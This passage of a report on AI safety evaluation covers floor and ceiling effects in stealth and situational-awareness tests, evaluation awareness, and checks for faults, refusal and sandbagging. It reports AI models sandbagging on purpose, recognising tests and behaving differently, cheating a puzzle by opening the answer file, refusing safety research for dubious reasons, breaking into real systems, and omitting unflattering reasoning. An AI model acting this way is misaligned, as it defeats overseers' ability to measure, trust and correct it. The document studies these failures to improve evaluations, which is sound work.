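In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues rejected the explanation based on metrics but supported the one based on too few samples. They kept the strict score, sampled far more answers, and found that small models succeeded roughly once in 100,000 tries on tasks where ordinary tests gave them zero. These success rates rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks they rose faster than the usual mathematical relationship predicts.

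Other studies found jumps that smoother metrics did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions and two of math problems, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, this threshold remained when they measured the probability assigned to the correct answer instead of accuracy.

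Schaeffer himself later found limits to what a smoother metric can do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. A continuous metric that includes those options did not make performance predictable again.

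Chance in training may explain some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting values and tested them on sums longer than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that failed, even under a continuous metric. As models grew, the share that did well increased gradually. A developer who trains only one model of each size sees one result per size, so a gradual change in the odds can look like a sudden jump.

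Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar effect within single training runs. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different point in each run but earlier on average in larger models. These experiments used models with at most 410 million parameters and simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, so they do not show that stealth would appear in the same way in a much larger model.

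On balance, the evidence suggests that strict scoring and small samples cause many apparent jumps, but not all. A tester who sees only zeros cannot tell in advance whether a coming jump will be an artifact of the test or a sudden gain in ability. Partial credit or a large-sample estimate may reveal gradual progress, but may give little warning of an ability that appears suddenly.

#### Why the strict score may matter most for harm

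A jump in score that comes from the choice of metric can still reflect a jump in danger. If a covert attack does harm only when every step goes unnoticed, the risk depends on the chance of completing all the steps undetected. In the ten-step example, raising reliability from 70% to 90% per step raises that chance from 3% to 35%, so the risk grows more than tenfold even though the underlying progress is smooth. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, such a change may be predictable, but that doesn't make it harmless.

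Some harms do not follow this pattern, because an attack may do damage before overseers discover it. The strict score understates the risk of these harms. Evaluators using a stealth suite should therefore report both complete success, to judge the present danger, and a finer measure, to judge how fast danger is approaching.

### How to report a floor result

Guidance for medical reviewers in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The equivalent for a stealth task fits into six steps:

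1. **Give the counts.** For each task, state the number of successes and attempts, the pass mark, and how many actions the model could take per attempt.
2. **Give the upper limit.** For zero successes, use 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and say which model version, prompts and tools it applies to.
3. **Say what the test could have missed.** With 50 attempts, a model needs a solve rate of about 3.2% to have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.
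4. **Describe the failures.** Say how many attempts ended because the overseer became suspicious, how many failed unnoticed, and roughly how far each got. Leave out details that would help a model evade oversight.
5. **Say which checks support the result.** Include checks for technical faults, refusal and sandbagging.
6. **Limit the conclusion.** Do not report two zeros as evidence of no progress, and do not treat a low solve rate as safe without considering how many chances the model would have in use.

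A report on one such task might read: "The model succeeded in 0 of 50 attempts, so its solve rate under these conditions is probably below 5.8%. The overseer became suspicious in 31 attempts, and the model ran out of time unnoticed in the other 19. The previous model also scored zero, but this test could not have reliably detected an increase from 0.1% to 0.8%."

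## Reading a near-perfect score on self-knowledge tasks

Models tend to score zero on stealth tasks but near the maximum on self-knowledge tasks, where a strong model's few remaining errors may come from flaws in the test.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, which fall into seven categories:

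- facts about language models and about the model itself
- influence, meaning what the model can and cannot affect in the world
- stages, meaning whether a text comes from training, testing or real use
- introspection, such as predicting its own output
- self-recognition, meaning telling its own writing from someone else's
- identity, meaning following instructions that depend on knowing which model it is
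- anti-imitation, meaning not copying the patterns of human text when asked not to

The full SAD benchmark is expensive to run, so testers often use SAD-mini, which has five multiple-choice tasks with 2,904 questions in total. All five tasks belong to the facts, influence and stages categories, so SAD-mini leaves out the other four categories.

Inspect Evals' *SAD* documents an open-source version of SAD-mini and gives the original scores of two 2024 models alongside results from a December 2025 rerun.

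| Task | Questions | What the model must know | Claude 3 Haiku (original, rerun) | Claude 3 Opus (original, rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human defaults | 1,200 | Which things that are true of people are true of it | 58%, 60% | 94%, 95% |
| Facts about language models | 249 | How such models work | 80%, 79% | 87%, 86% |
| Influence | 255 | What it can affect | 61%, 58% | 80%, 84% |
| Stages, full | 800 | At which stage it probably met a text | 30%, 30% | 51%, 47% |
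| Stages, oversight | 400 | Whether a text comes from a test or from real use | 49%, 50% | 55%, 52% |

Opus's prompt, unlike Haiku's, included a reminder that it was a language model, so the gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in prompts.

The floor on these tasks is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% on a question with four options and 50% on a yes-or-no question. SAD's scoring formula also gives an answer in an invalid format the credit that a guess would earn on average, so ignoring the format moves a model's score toward chance rather than zero. Opus's 55% on the oversight task was therefore only about a tenth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and with a standard error of 2.5 points, Opus could have been guessing.

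In 2024, the same model scored near the ceiling on one task and near the floor on another, so the average of its five scores, about 73%, doesn't reflect its performance on either task.

Question wording may explain part of the low oversight score. Some models that guess on the original questions do better when asked plainly whether a prompt is from an evaluation.

Human scores are an awkward baseline for most of these questions, because people can answer them only from what they know about language models, not from self-knowledge. An expert's score would still help estimate the practical ceiling, since a question that no informed person can answer correctly is probably flawed.

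#### Newer models

TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a page that tracks dangerous abilities, lists SAD-mini totals for newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) scored 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79%, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the newest model listed, scored 85%. TakeOverBench gives no scores for the separate tasks, so the totals can be interpreted in very different ways.

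For example, a model that answered every question correctly in the first three tasks and scored at chance on both stages tasks would score 75% with tasks weighted equally, or 72% with questions weighted equally. So o1-preview's 75% could come from three saturated tasks and two at the floor, or from middling scores on all five.

Opus 4.5's total of 85% is too high for it to have been guessing on both stages tasks. Even with perfect scores on the other three tasks, it would need to average about 63% on those two, which is far above guessing. In that case, it could still have been guessing on the oversight questions if it got between 71% and 75% of the full stages questions right. The total therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 can tell a test from real use.

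The totals also depend on the setup. TakeOverBench lists Claude 3 Opus at 67%, six points below the average of the scores in the table, probably because the prompts differed. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is also six points.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

The oversight questions test for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being evaluated. This ability matters more than most other kinds of self-knowledge because a model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it.

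In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a test for this ability alone. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked nine leading models questions about where each one came from.

The team measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Only the order of the ratings counts, so a model can't raise its score by rating every transcript as a likely test.

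The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of a model working as an agent, using tools over many steps. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still scored below a simple human baseline. The overall score therefore had room to rise, but the score on agent transcripts was already near the top of the scale. Stealth tests also run models as agents, so the agent score is more relevant to them.

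#### Newer scores

Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 746 newer transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest. Google's scores rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues also found two problems whose effects can be larger than the differences between models, even though the rising scores make the measure look sound.

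The score depends partly on how the question is worded. Needham's team chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, AUROC rose by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 almost never called certain coding and office tasks evaluations when asked about the motive behind them, but it did so about 90% of the time or more when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of realistic work.

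The other problem is which model wrote the real-use transcripts. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models. Which model was in the conversation explained 11% of the variation in ratings and could change the ranking of the models being tested.

The realism of the evaluation matters at least as much. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Researchers there summarized tasks from logs of their own staff working with the coding assistant Claude Code, then had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment. When shown a real log and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation, most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62%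 of the time.

The same models easily recognized the institute's sabotage tests, which ran in the same simulated environment, and often cited the high stakes. Souly and colleagues suspect that this recognition is partly unavoidable, because people do not yet give models many such tasks in real life.

The same ability can produce a score near the floor or near the ceiling, depending on which transcripts the test uses. A high score on an unrealistic test may show only that the test is easy to spot. Testers have to give the old and new models the same transcripts before concluding that the new model recognizes tests better.

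### How saturation shows

A test can be saturated well below 100%, because errors in the test itself lower the highest score a knowledgeable model can get. Three symptoms help identify this.

**Gaps between models shrink near the top of the scale.** If each new model makes half as many errors as the last, a score of 80% rises to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5. Small gains near the top are therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

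**The remaining errors come from the answer key.** Inspect Evals removed one broken question from the influence task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page, which shows individual questions and answers, has a subtler case, a question that asked OpenAI's o1-mini to predict its own earlier response. The key had "Arena." with a full stop, the model replied "Answer: Arena", and the grader marked it wrong. The model had broken an instruction to give only the response, but it had predicted the right word. The page lists the question with a solve rate of 0%, which makes it look extremely hard.

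Other questions have more than one defensible answer. The full stages task asks whether a model most likely saw a text in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Test questions often end up on the public web and then in pretraining data. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably choose either pretraining or testing, but only one answer is scored as correct.

**Rankings change when someone repeats the test.** In the December 2025 rerun, Claude 3 Opus dropped more than four points on the full stages task and gained more than three on influence. Slightly different versions of the model may explain the changes, according to Inspect Evals. Until a correction in March 2026, its version of the stages tasks also used random seeds that weren't reproducible between runs. Scores vary between runs on any test, but the variation becomes a problem when it is as large as the gaps between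 the leading models, which is much more likely near a ceiling.

#### An example with four flawed questions

On a hypothetical 100-question test with 4 wrong answers in its key, model X scores 95% and model Y scores 96%.

A model that knows everything gives the true answer to all 100 questions, loses the four flawed ones and scores 96%. That is the real ceiling. But neither total shows how a model did on the flawed questions, so each is compatible with a range of results on the 96 sound ones:

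| | Model X (95%) | Model Y (96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed all 4 flawed questions | 95 of 96 sound questions right (99%) | 96 of 96 right (100%) |
| Matched the wrong key on all 4 | 91 of 96 right (95%) | 92 of 96 right (96%) |

If X missed all four and Y matched all four, then X got 99% of the sound questions right and Y got 96%. X would be the better model, even though the published ranking puts Y ahead.

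Ambiguous questions add noise even when two models have equal knowledge. Suppose each of the four ambiguous questions has two defensible answers and a model picks one at random. Two models with perfect knowledge would then each score between 96% and 100%, and their scores would differ 73% of the time.

Ordinary sampling error is larger still. With 100 questions, the difference between two scores near 95% has a standard error of about three points, so a one-point gap means very little. A tester would need about 6,700 questions to reliably detect a true difference between 95% and 96%, or fewer if the models tend to miss the same questions. Adding questions reduces sampling error but not the error from a flawed answer key, if 4% of the new questions are flawed too.

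Checking the answer key is more effective, and it takes little time when scores are near the ceiling. X and Y missed at most nine different questions between them, so an expert could review all of those in an afternoon. This would not find flawed questions where both models gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the expert should also check a random sample of the questions on which both were marked correct.

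A score is suspect if it is higher than a model would get by answering every question correctly. A model that scores 100% on this test has given four wrong answers that match errors in the answer key, most likely because the answers were in its training data.

### When the measure turns back

A saturated score stays high as models improve, but some measures of evaluation awareness can fall while the ability grows. The main example is spoken awareness, the rate at which a model mentions in its reasoning or answers that it may be in a test. Developers like this measure because an automated grader can search thousands of transcripts for such remarks.

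The rate depends on how often the model recognizes a test and how often it then mentions it. Leaving false alarms aside, the spoken rate is one multiplied by the other. Three imaginary models show what can happen:

| Model | Recognizes the test | Mentions it when it does | Spoken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| F | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| G | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Recognition and the spoken rate both rise from E to F. From F to G, recognition rises again but the spoken rate falls by two-thirds. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that G was the least aware of the three.

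Souly and colleagues found that the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5, but recognized tests at least about as accurately when asked directly. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Without reasoning, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%. When asked directly, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 in some settings and about the same in others. The institute saw the same pattern in the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which mentioned testing less than Opus 4.5 but recognized tests better when asked.

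The evidence for a real reversal is still modest. The gain in recognition was small, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Opus 4.5 might have noticed fewer tests on its own, or noticed just as many and said so less often.

#### Spoken awareness in 2026

Several newer models speak about testing more often:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more spoken awareness than in earlier models. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished evaluations from real use.
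- For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes spoken awareness as in line with previous models.
- Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Apollo Research, an outside tester. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%, with both at the same reasoning setting.

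These figures show that spoken awareness has not simply peaked and declined, but they do not form a single trend either, because the rate depends heavily on the test. For Sonnet 4.5, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives a rate of about 13%, roughly a third of what Souly and colleagues measured with reasoning on. Astra's rate rose from 41.1% to 50.6% when Apollo let it reason for longer, and a model that writes more has more opportunities to mention a test.

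The rate also depends on what the testers can read. Souly and colleagues recorded no spoken awareness in GPT-5, but they could not see its reasoning. The trade news site Forkast reported a fall from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's later card, Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning for the comparison with Astra. If Apollo also lacked access in the earlier test, that may explain part of the fall.

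Future models may be able to keep thoughts about being tested out of their written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning significantly better than earlier models, and Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best of its models at this. These findings make it less reassuring when a model rarely mentions being tested, though neither shows that the models hide their awareness of tests.

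#### How to use the spoken rate

The rate at which a model says it is being tested is best read as a lower limit on how often it recognizes tests. A model that correctly identifies a test in 40% of transcripts recognizes at least that many, while one that mentions testing in 2% may recognize anywhere from 2% to nearly all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise states that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware.

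False alarms make even the lower limit uncertain, so testers need a rate from real use for comparison. Beam had similar rates in real use and in its safety tests, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI used a simulator to replay more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The comparison is therefore rough, but the difference suggests that Astra noticed something artificial about the simulator.

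A saturated test needs harder questions or a corrected answer key. Adding questions will not fix a measure of how often a model says it is being tested, because a middling rate could come from a model that rarely recognizes tests or from one that recognizes nearly all of them but rarely says so. The tester needs a second measure, such as asking the model directly or examining its internal activity. If recognition rises while the model mentions being tested less often, the rate of those mentions is no longer a useful warning sign.

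### What a near-perfect score still supports

A near-perfect score on a self-knowledge task is good evidence that the model can give the right answers when asked, provided it did not memorize them. A developer can then no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that knowledge. The score does not measure how far the model's understanding extends beyond the test.

A near-perfect score is also weak evidence about what the model will do with the knowledge. On a test, the model can tell from the question which fact matters, but in real work it has to notice that a fact about its situation is relevant, work out what follows, and act on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79% on SAD-mini, yet it failed every attempt at eight of Google's eleven situational-awareness challenges, most of which require these steps. These results are from one model, and 79% is not a near-perfect score, but a large gap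 between knowing and acting is clearly possible.

Self-knowledge and talk of testing also would not have predicted how well two Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, did at stealth. Sonnet 5's internal activity largely separated tests from real use, but it almost never succeeded on Anthropic's stealth tests. Mythos 5.1 did not stand out in what it said about being tested, but it was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

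A more direct check would pair each question with an action. For example, the tester could ask a model whether a prompt comes from an evaluation, then separately instruct it to reply in English to evaluation prompts and in German to all others. Older models have sometimes passed one half of such a pair and failed the other. If the two scores rose together across many models, testers could use the questions, which are easier to run, in place of the action tests. Until someone shows that the scores do rise together, a high self-knowledge score is mainly a reason to run the action tests.

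A near-perfect score still matters for Google's inability argument, which assumes that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Questions that almost every model can answer may cover much of that awareness. Once a model has answered them all, the argument has to rest on the model's inability to use what it knows, or on its lack of stealth.

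## Checking that a low or high score reflects real ability

A model can fail a stealth task because a tool crashed, or pass one because the overseer missed an obvious violation. It makes sense to check a low score first for faults in the test, then for weak elicitation, refusal and sandbagging. Faults are the easiest to find, and until they are fixed the other checks can mislead.

### Faults in the test

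When a task's software is broken, many attempts tend to stop at the same step with the same error message, and strong models tend to fail as often as weak ones. The simplest test is to have a person or a script carry out a known correct solution inside the task. If that also fails, a model's score of zero isn't evidence about its ability. Evaluators can check the grader similarly by giving it attempts that they know should pass or fail.

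*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical fault in a test of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. With two of the models, many games timed out, which made testing slow or changed the scores significantly between computers. The team dropped the task for those models.

Other faults stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed the fourth, which was in a set of transcripts the search had left out. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

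### Too little elicitation

Even on a working task, a model may score low because it had too few attempts, too little computing budget or poor tools. Signs of this include attempts that run out of time while still making progress, and a solve rate still rising at the largest budget tried. The evaluator can check by running the task again with several budgets and better tools. If the score keeps rising, the evaluator should report it as a lower limit on the model's ability.

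A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to make computer code run faster. With a new scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than double its result under the standard setup. Anthropic's threshold was 300-fold, which it equates to 40 hours of expert work, so the model exceeded the threshold only with the new scaffold.

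Anthropic put less effort into elicitation on its sabotage tests. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing under monitoring, and 16% without written reasoning. Anthropic tried different prompts but did not fine-tune the model for the task, and it accepts that the model might have succeeded under other conditions. On a second test, which measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to go unnoticed, Opus 4.6 was so clearly under-elicited that Anthropic had no confidence in the results.

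Uneven elicitation can also create a false trend. In a 2026 post about its audits, Anthropic warns that differences in failure rates between models may partly reflect its failure to find the setup that best brings out the problem in each one. Ability scores can be skewed in the same way. If testers spend a month on prompts for a new model but reuse old results for its predecessor, part of the measured gain comes from the extra work on prompts.

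### Refusal

Stealth tasks require a model to act covertly, which developers usually train models not to do. Open refusals are easy to spot in a transcript, but partial ones are harder to see because the model may do the ordinary work and ignore the hidden objective. Evaluators should count refusals separately from failures. If a model refuses in 30 of 50 runs and succeeds in 5 of the other 20, its solve rate is 10% overall but 25% when refusals are excluded.

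An evaluator can tell refusal from inability by giving the model a harmless task with the same steps, or by testing a version of the model that refuses less. Anthropic has such a version of Opus 4.6.

A developer may miss these refusals in its own testing. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes declined AI safety research tasks for dubious reasons, and Anthropic had not noticed these refusals. Anthropic says they were rare in ordinary use and easy to get around, and that Opus 4.6 was much less prone to them.

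Refusal can spread when several agents work together. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. Researchers had assigned a group of agents to find training data that could make a model misbehave but that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused as well. Slow progress led a supervisor to investigate, but only after three days. Someone who saw only the output might have concluded that the agents were unable to do the task.

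### Sandbagging

A sandbagging model appears to be trying to do well. Possible signs of sandbagging are mistakes that don't fit the rest of the model's work, a score well below what related tests predict, and a large gain after a small change to the prompt, though all of these can have other causes.

Taylor and colleagues report an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested how well people can tell sandbagging models, which underperform on purpose, from honest ones. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform unless a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and another 80 hours in a second phase when it could train them.

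| Model | What it really did | Blue team's suspicion, first phase | Blue team's suspicion, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules of the game rewarded strong claims.

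Reading transcripts turned up nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose mistakes resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. Yew really was weak, a small model padded to look larger, but the team distrusted it, largely because they had expected better results. Changing the prompt was no more reliable than reading transcripts. Some honest models' scores rose more than Cedar's did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task.

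Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, did better. They pointed to deception in Cedar across many tests, but they also flagged other models for harmless habits such as double negatives. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

The most effective method was training each model on a single correct demonstration of the task. Cedar's scores then rose roughly in line with how much it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later analysis found it would have raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points. That is much more than the 13 points Oak gained when given its trigger, so the training must have done more than uncover hidden ability. Honest models also improved, by 10 points on some tests, so Baobab remained under suspicion.

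Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the task to get scores that better reflect their ability. An evaluator who does this for every model doesn't have to decide which ones were sandbagging. However, the method is awkward for stealth tasks. Someone has to supply a successful demonstration, because a model at the floor cannot, and the training may teach the skill that the test is meant to measure. Developers should therefore train only a copy that nobody will deploy.

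The exercise has other limits. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, and a model that sandbagged without such training might be easier to detect or harder to restore to full performance. The tests had clear right answers, unlike most stealth tasks. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate from a single blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice round.

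Anthropic's exercises had mixed results. A researcher working with an automated auditor found all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work and accused neither of the two honest ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide. In another exercise, the automated auditor working alone identified seven of ten unwanted behaviors. One of the three it missed was passive sandbagging on research, which Anthropic notes could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

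### Leaked tasks, shortcuts and lenient graders

A high score needs checking too, because the tasks may have leaked into the training data. If they have, the model may give the right answer with little visible work, and it will do better on the published tasks than on new ones of the same difficulty, so the best test is to write new tasks. Opus 4.6 scored highly on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, without written reasoning, although most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributed this to leaked answers. On problems that had not leaked, the model's success rate without written reasoning fell as the problems got longer, reaching 50% at those that take people about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem five times.

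Situational-awareness tasks can leak without anyone publishing an answer. For example, Google's public reports reveal the hidden obstacle in its Max Tokens task. Developers often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, into test files so that they can filter those files out of training data. The string doesn't help them filter out a description that someone else has written in their own words.

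A shortcut is a way to pass a task without using the ability it is meant to measure. In Secret Number, a task that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini, the model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, it gets a hint that the target is higher or lower, but 30% of these hints are false. The obvious shortcut is to open a file that contains the answer. Gemini often did this or got around the puzzle in some other way, even when the instructions prohibited cheating and allowed it to give up.

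The false hints in this task carry so little information that even a perfect honest strategy would succeed less than half the time, so a solve rate near 100% would show that a model was using a shortcut. Most tasks have no known limit of this kind, so the evaluator has to check successful attempts for shortcuts, close off any that turn up and run the task again.

To check whether a score reflects real ability, evaluators need to look at what the model did, including which files it opened, and not just its written reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its own reasoning completely and accurately, because researchers have found many cases in which models left out important, unflattering information.

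In a stealth task, the overseer's errors also change where the floor is. If the overseer misses 9% of clumsy violations, a model with no stealth will score about 9%, or four or five successes in 50 attempts. Evaluators can measure this error rate by planting known violations and counting how many the overseer catches. Anthropic tested the monitor for its internal coding agents this way, and the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attack transcripts. Anthropic checked the grading of SHADE-Arena less thoroughly, with staff reading only a small handful of the transcripts.

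### Why stealth and situational awareness are a special case

A model with good situational awareness is more likely to recognize a test of situational awareness, and a model with good stealth is better at failing a stealth test without arousing suspicion. A score of zero could therefore come from a model with very little of these abilities or from one with a great deal. Most other tests don't have this problem because the ability they measure doesn't help a model fake the result. For example, knowing a lot of chemistry doesn't help a model hide that knowledge.

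The motive for underperforming may also differ between tests. Anthropic points out that a model inclined to sabotage has a clearer reason to hide that inclination than a model skilled in virology has to hide its skill. The company considers sandbagging unlikely on math and programming tests, because it trained Opus 4.6 to do well on such tasks, but harder to rule out on tests of sabotage. The motive can also be benign. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says the company's August report mentions a model that underperforms because it is reluctant to be dishonest.

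Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens its argument about misalignment with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic itself says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The company's report lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. Outside scrutiny has been light so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organization METR using only the report.

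### What awareness of a test does to behavior

Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it notices a test, although researchers often assume that noticing a test makes a model behave better. It ran Gemini through three sets of scenarios: Secret Number, a story in which the model could use blackmail to avoid being wiped, and 40 office tasks that pressured it to act unethically, for example by inventing missing patient records before an audit. An automated grader read Gemini's full reasoning to identify what kind of situation the model thought it was in.

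Gemini acted unethically less often than it did overall when it believed the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it believed the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. These effects nearly canceled out, so Gemini behaved hardly any better in the attempts where it clearly recognized that the situation was artificial. These results are correlational and do not establish that the belief caused the behavior. Google DeepMind also cites evidence that Claude fits the usual assumption, misbehaving less when it mentions a test and more when researchers suppress those thoughts.

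The study measured conduct rather than ability, but the same beliefs could plausibly raise or lower an ability score. A model that sees a stealth task as a puzzle may try harder or look for a shortcut, while one that sees it as a safety test may refuse or hold back. Evaluators who find that a model recognized the test therefore also need to know what it thought the test was for.

In February, Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments was the possibility that a model reliably recognizes tests and acts differently in them. It judged this risk adequately managed for Opus 4.6, partly because it also had data from real use. It ran most of its key tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing internal signals that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. By August, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it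 believed. Kumari reports that the company plans to keep developing arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as arguments based on monitoring models in use.

The November figures are higher again. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested that it thought it was being tested and let this affect a substantive choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or even whether they changed for the better.

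### Do weaker models give the warning first?

One reason to trust a low score is that a model needs considerable skill to hide its skill, so testers should see ability rising in earlier, clumsier models before any model can conceal it. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February. Opus 4.5 was poor at scheming subtly, even when testers deliberately tried to make it scheme, and Opus 4.6 was not a large step up. Anthropic therefore thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could get through all the tests by deception without being caught.

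The argument requires each new model to be only a small step up from the last, and not all of Anthropic's later steps were small. Its August report gives the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as the example of a large step, and thezvi estimates that jump at several release cycles' worth of progress. The report also acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Google's situational-awareness scores have already jumped this way once, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

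It also needs a test that registers the rise before models can hide it. Failing convincingly may take much less skill than succeeding, since the model only has to look like its weaker predecessors. Suppose the imaginary models in the first section could sandbag convincingly from an ability of 30. On the matched suite, models A and B, with abilities of 10 and 20, score 20% and 40%, so the trend is visible before any model can sandbag convincingly. On the hard suite, every model up to an ability of 65 scores zero even without sandbagging. If a later model with an ability of 95 deliberately scored zero, its score would match the earlier ones, and the floor effect would have removed the warning that the reply relies on.

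Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests that a model with consistent bad goals might need strong covert abilities for those goals to survive training. If so, models with a reason to hide would tend to be good at it, and the open failures of well-behaved models would be a poor guide to them. Redwood also argues that neither ability tests nor auditing games strongly support developers' claims that their assessments would catch such a model.

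The reply is therefore strongest when scores are in the middle of the range and each model is only slightly more capable than the last. A score that falls while general ability rises, as Gemini 3 Pro's did on Oversight Pattern, deserves particular attention. Google found no sandbagging when it read that model's transcripts, but the same method cleared Cedar.

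## Choosing task difficulties that cover the range below the danger level

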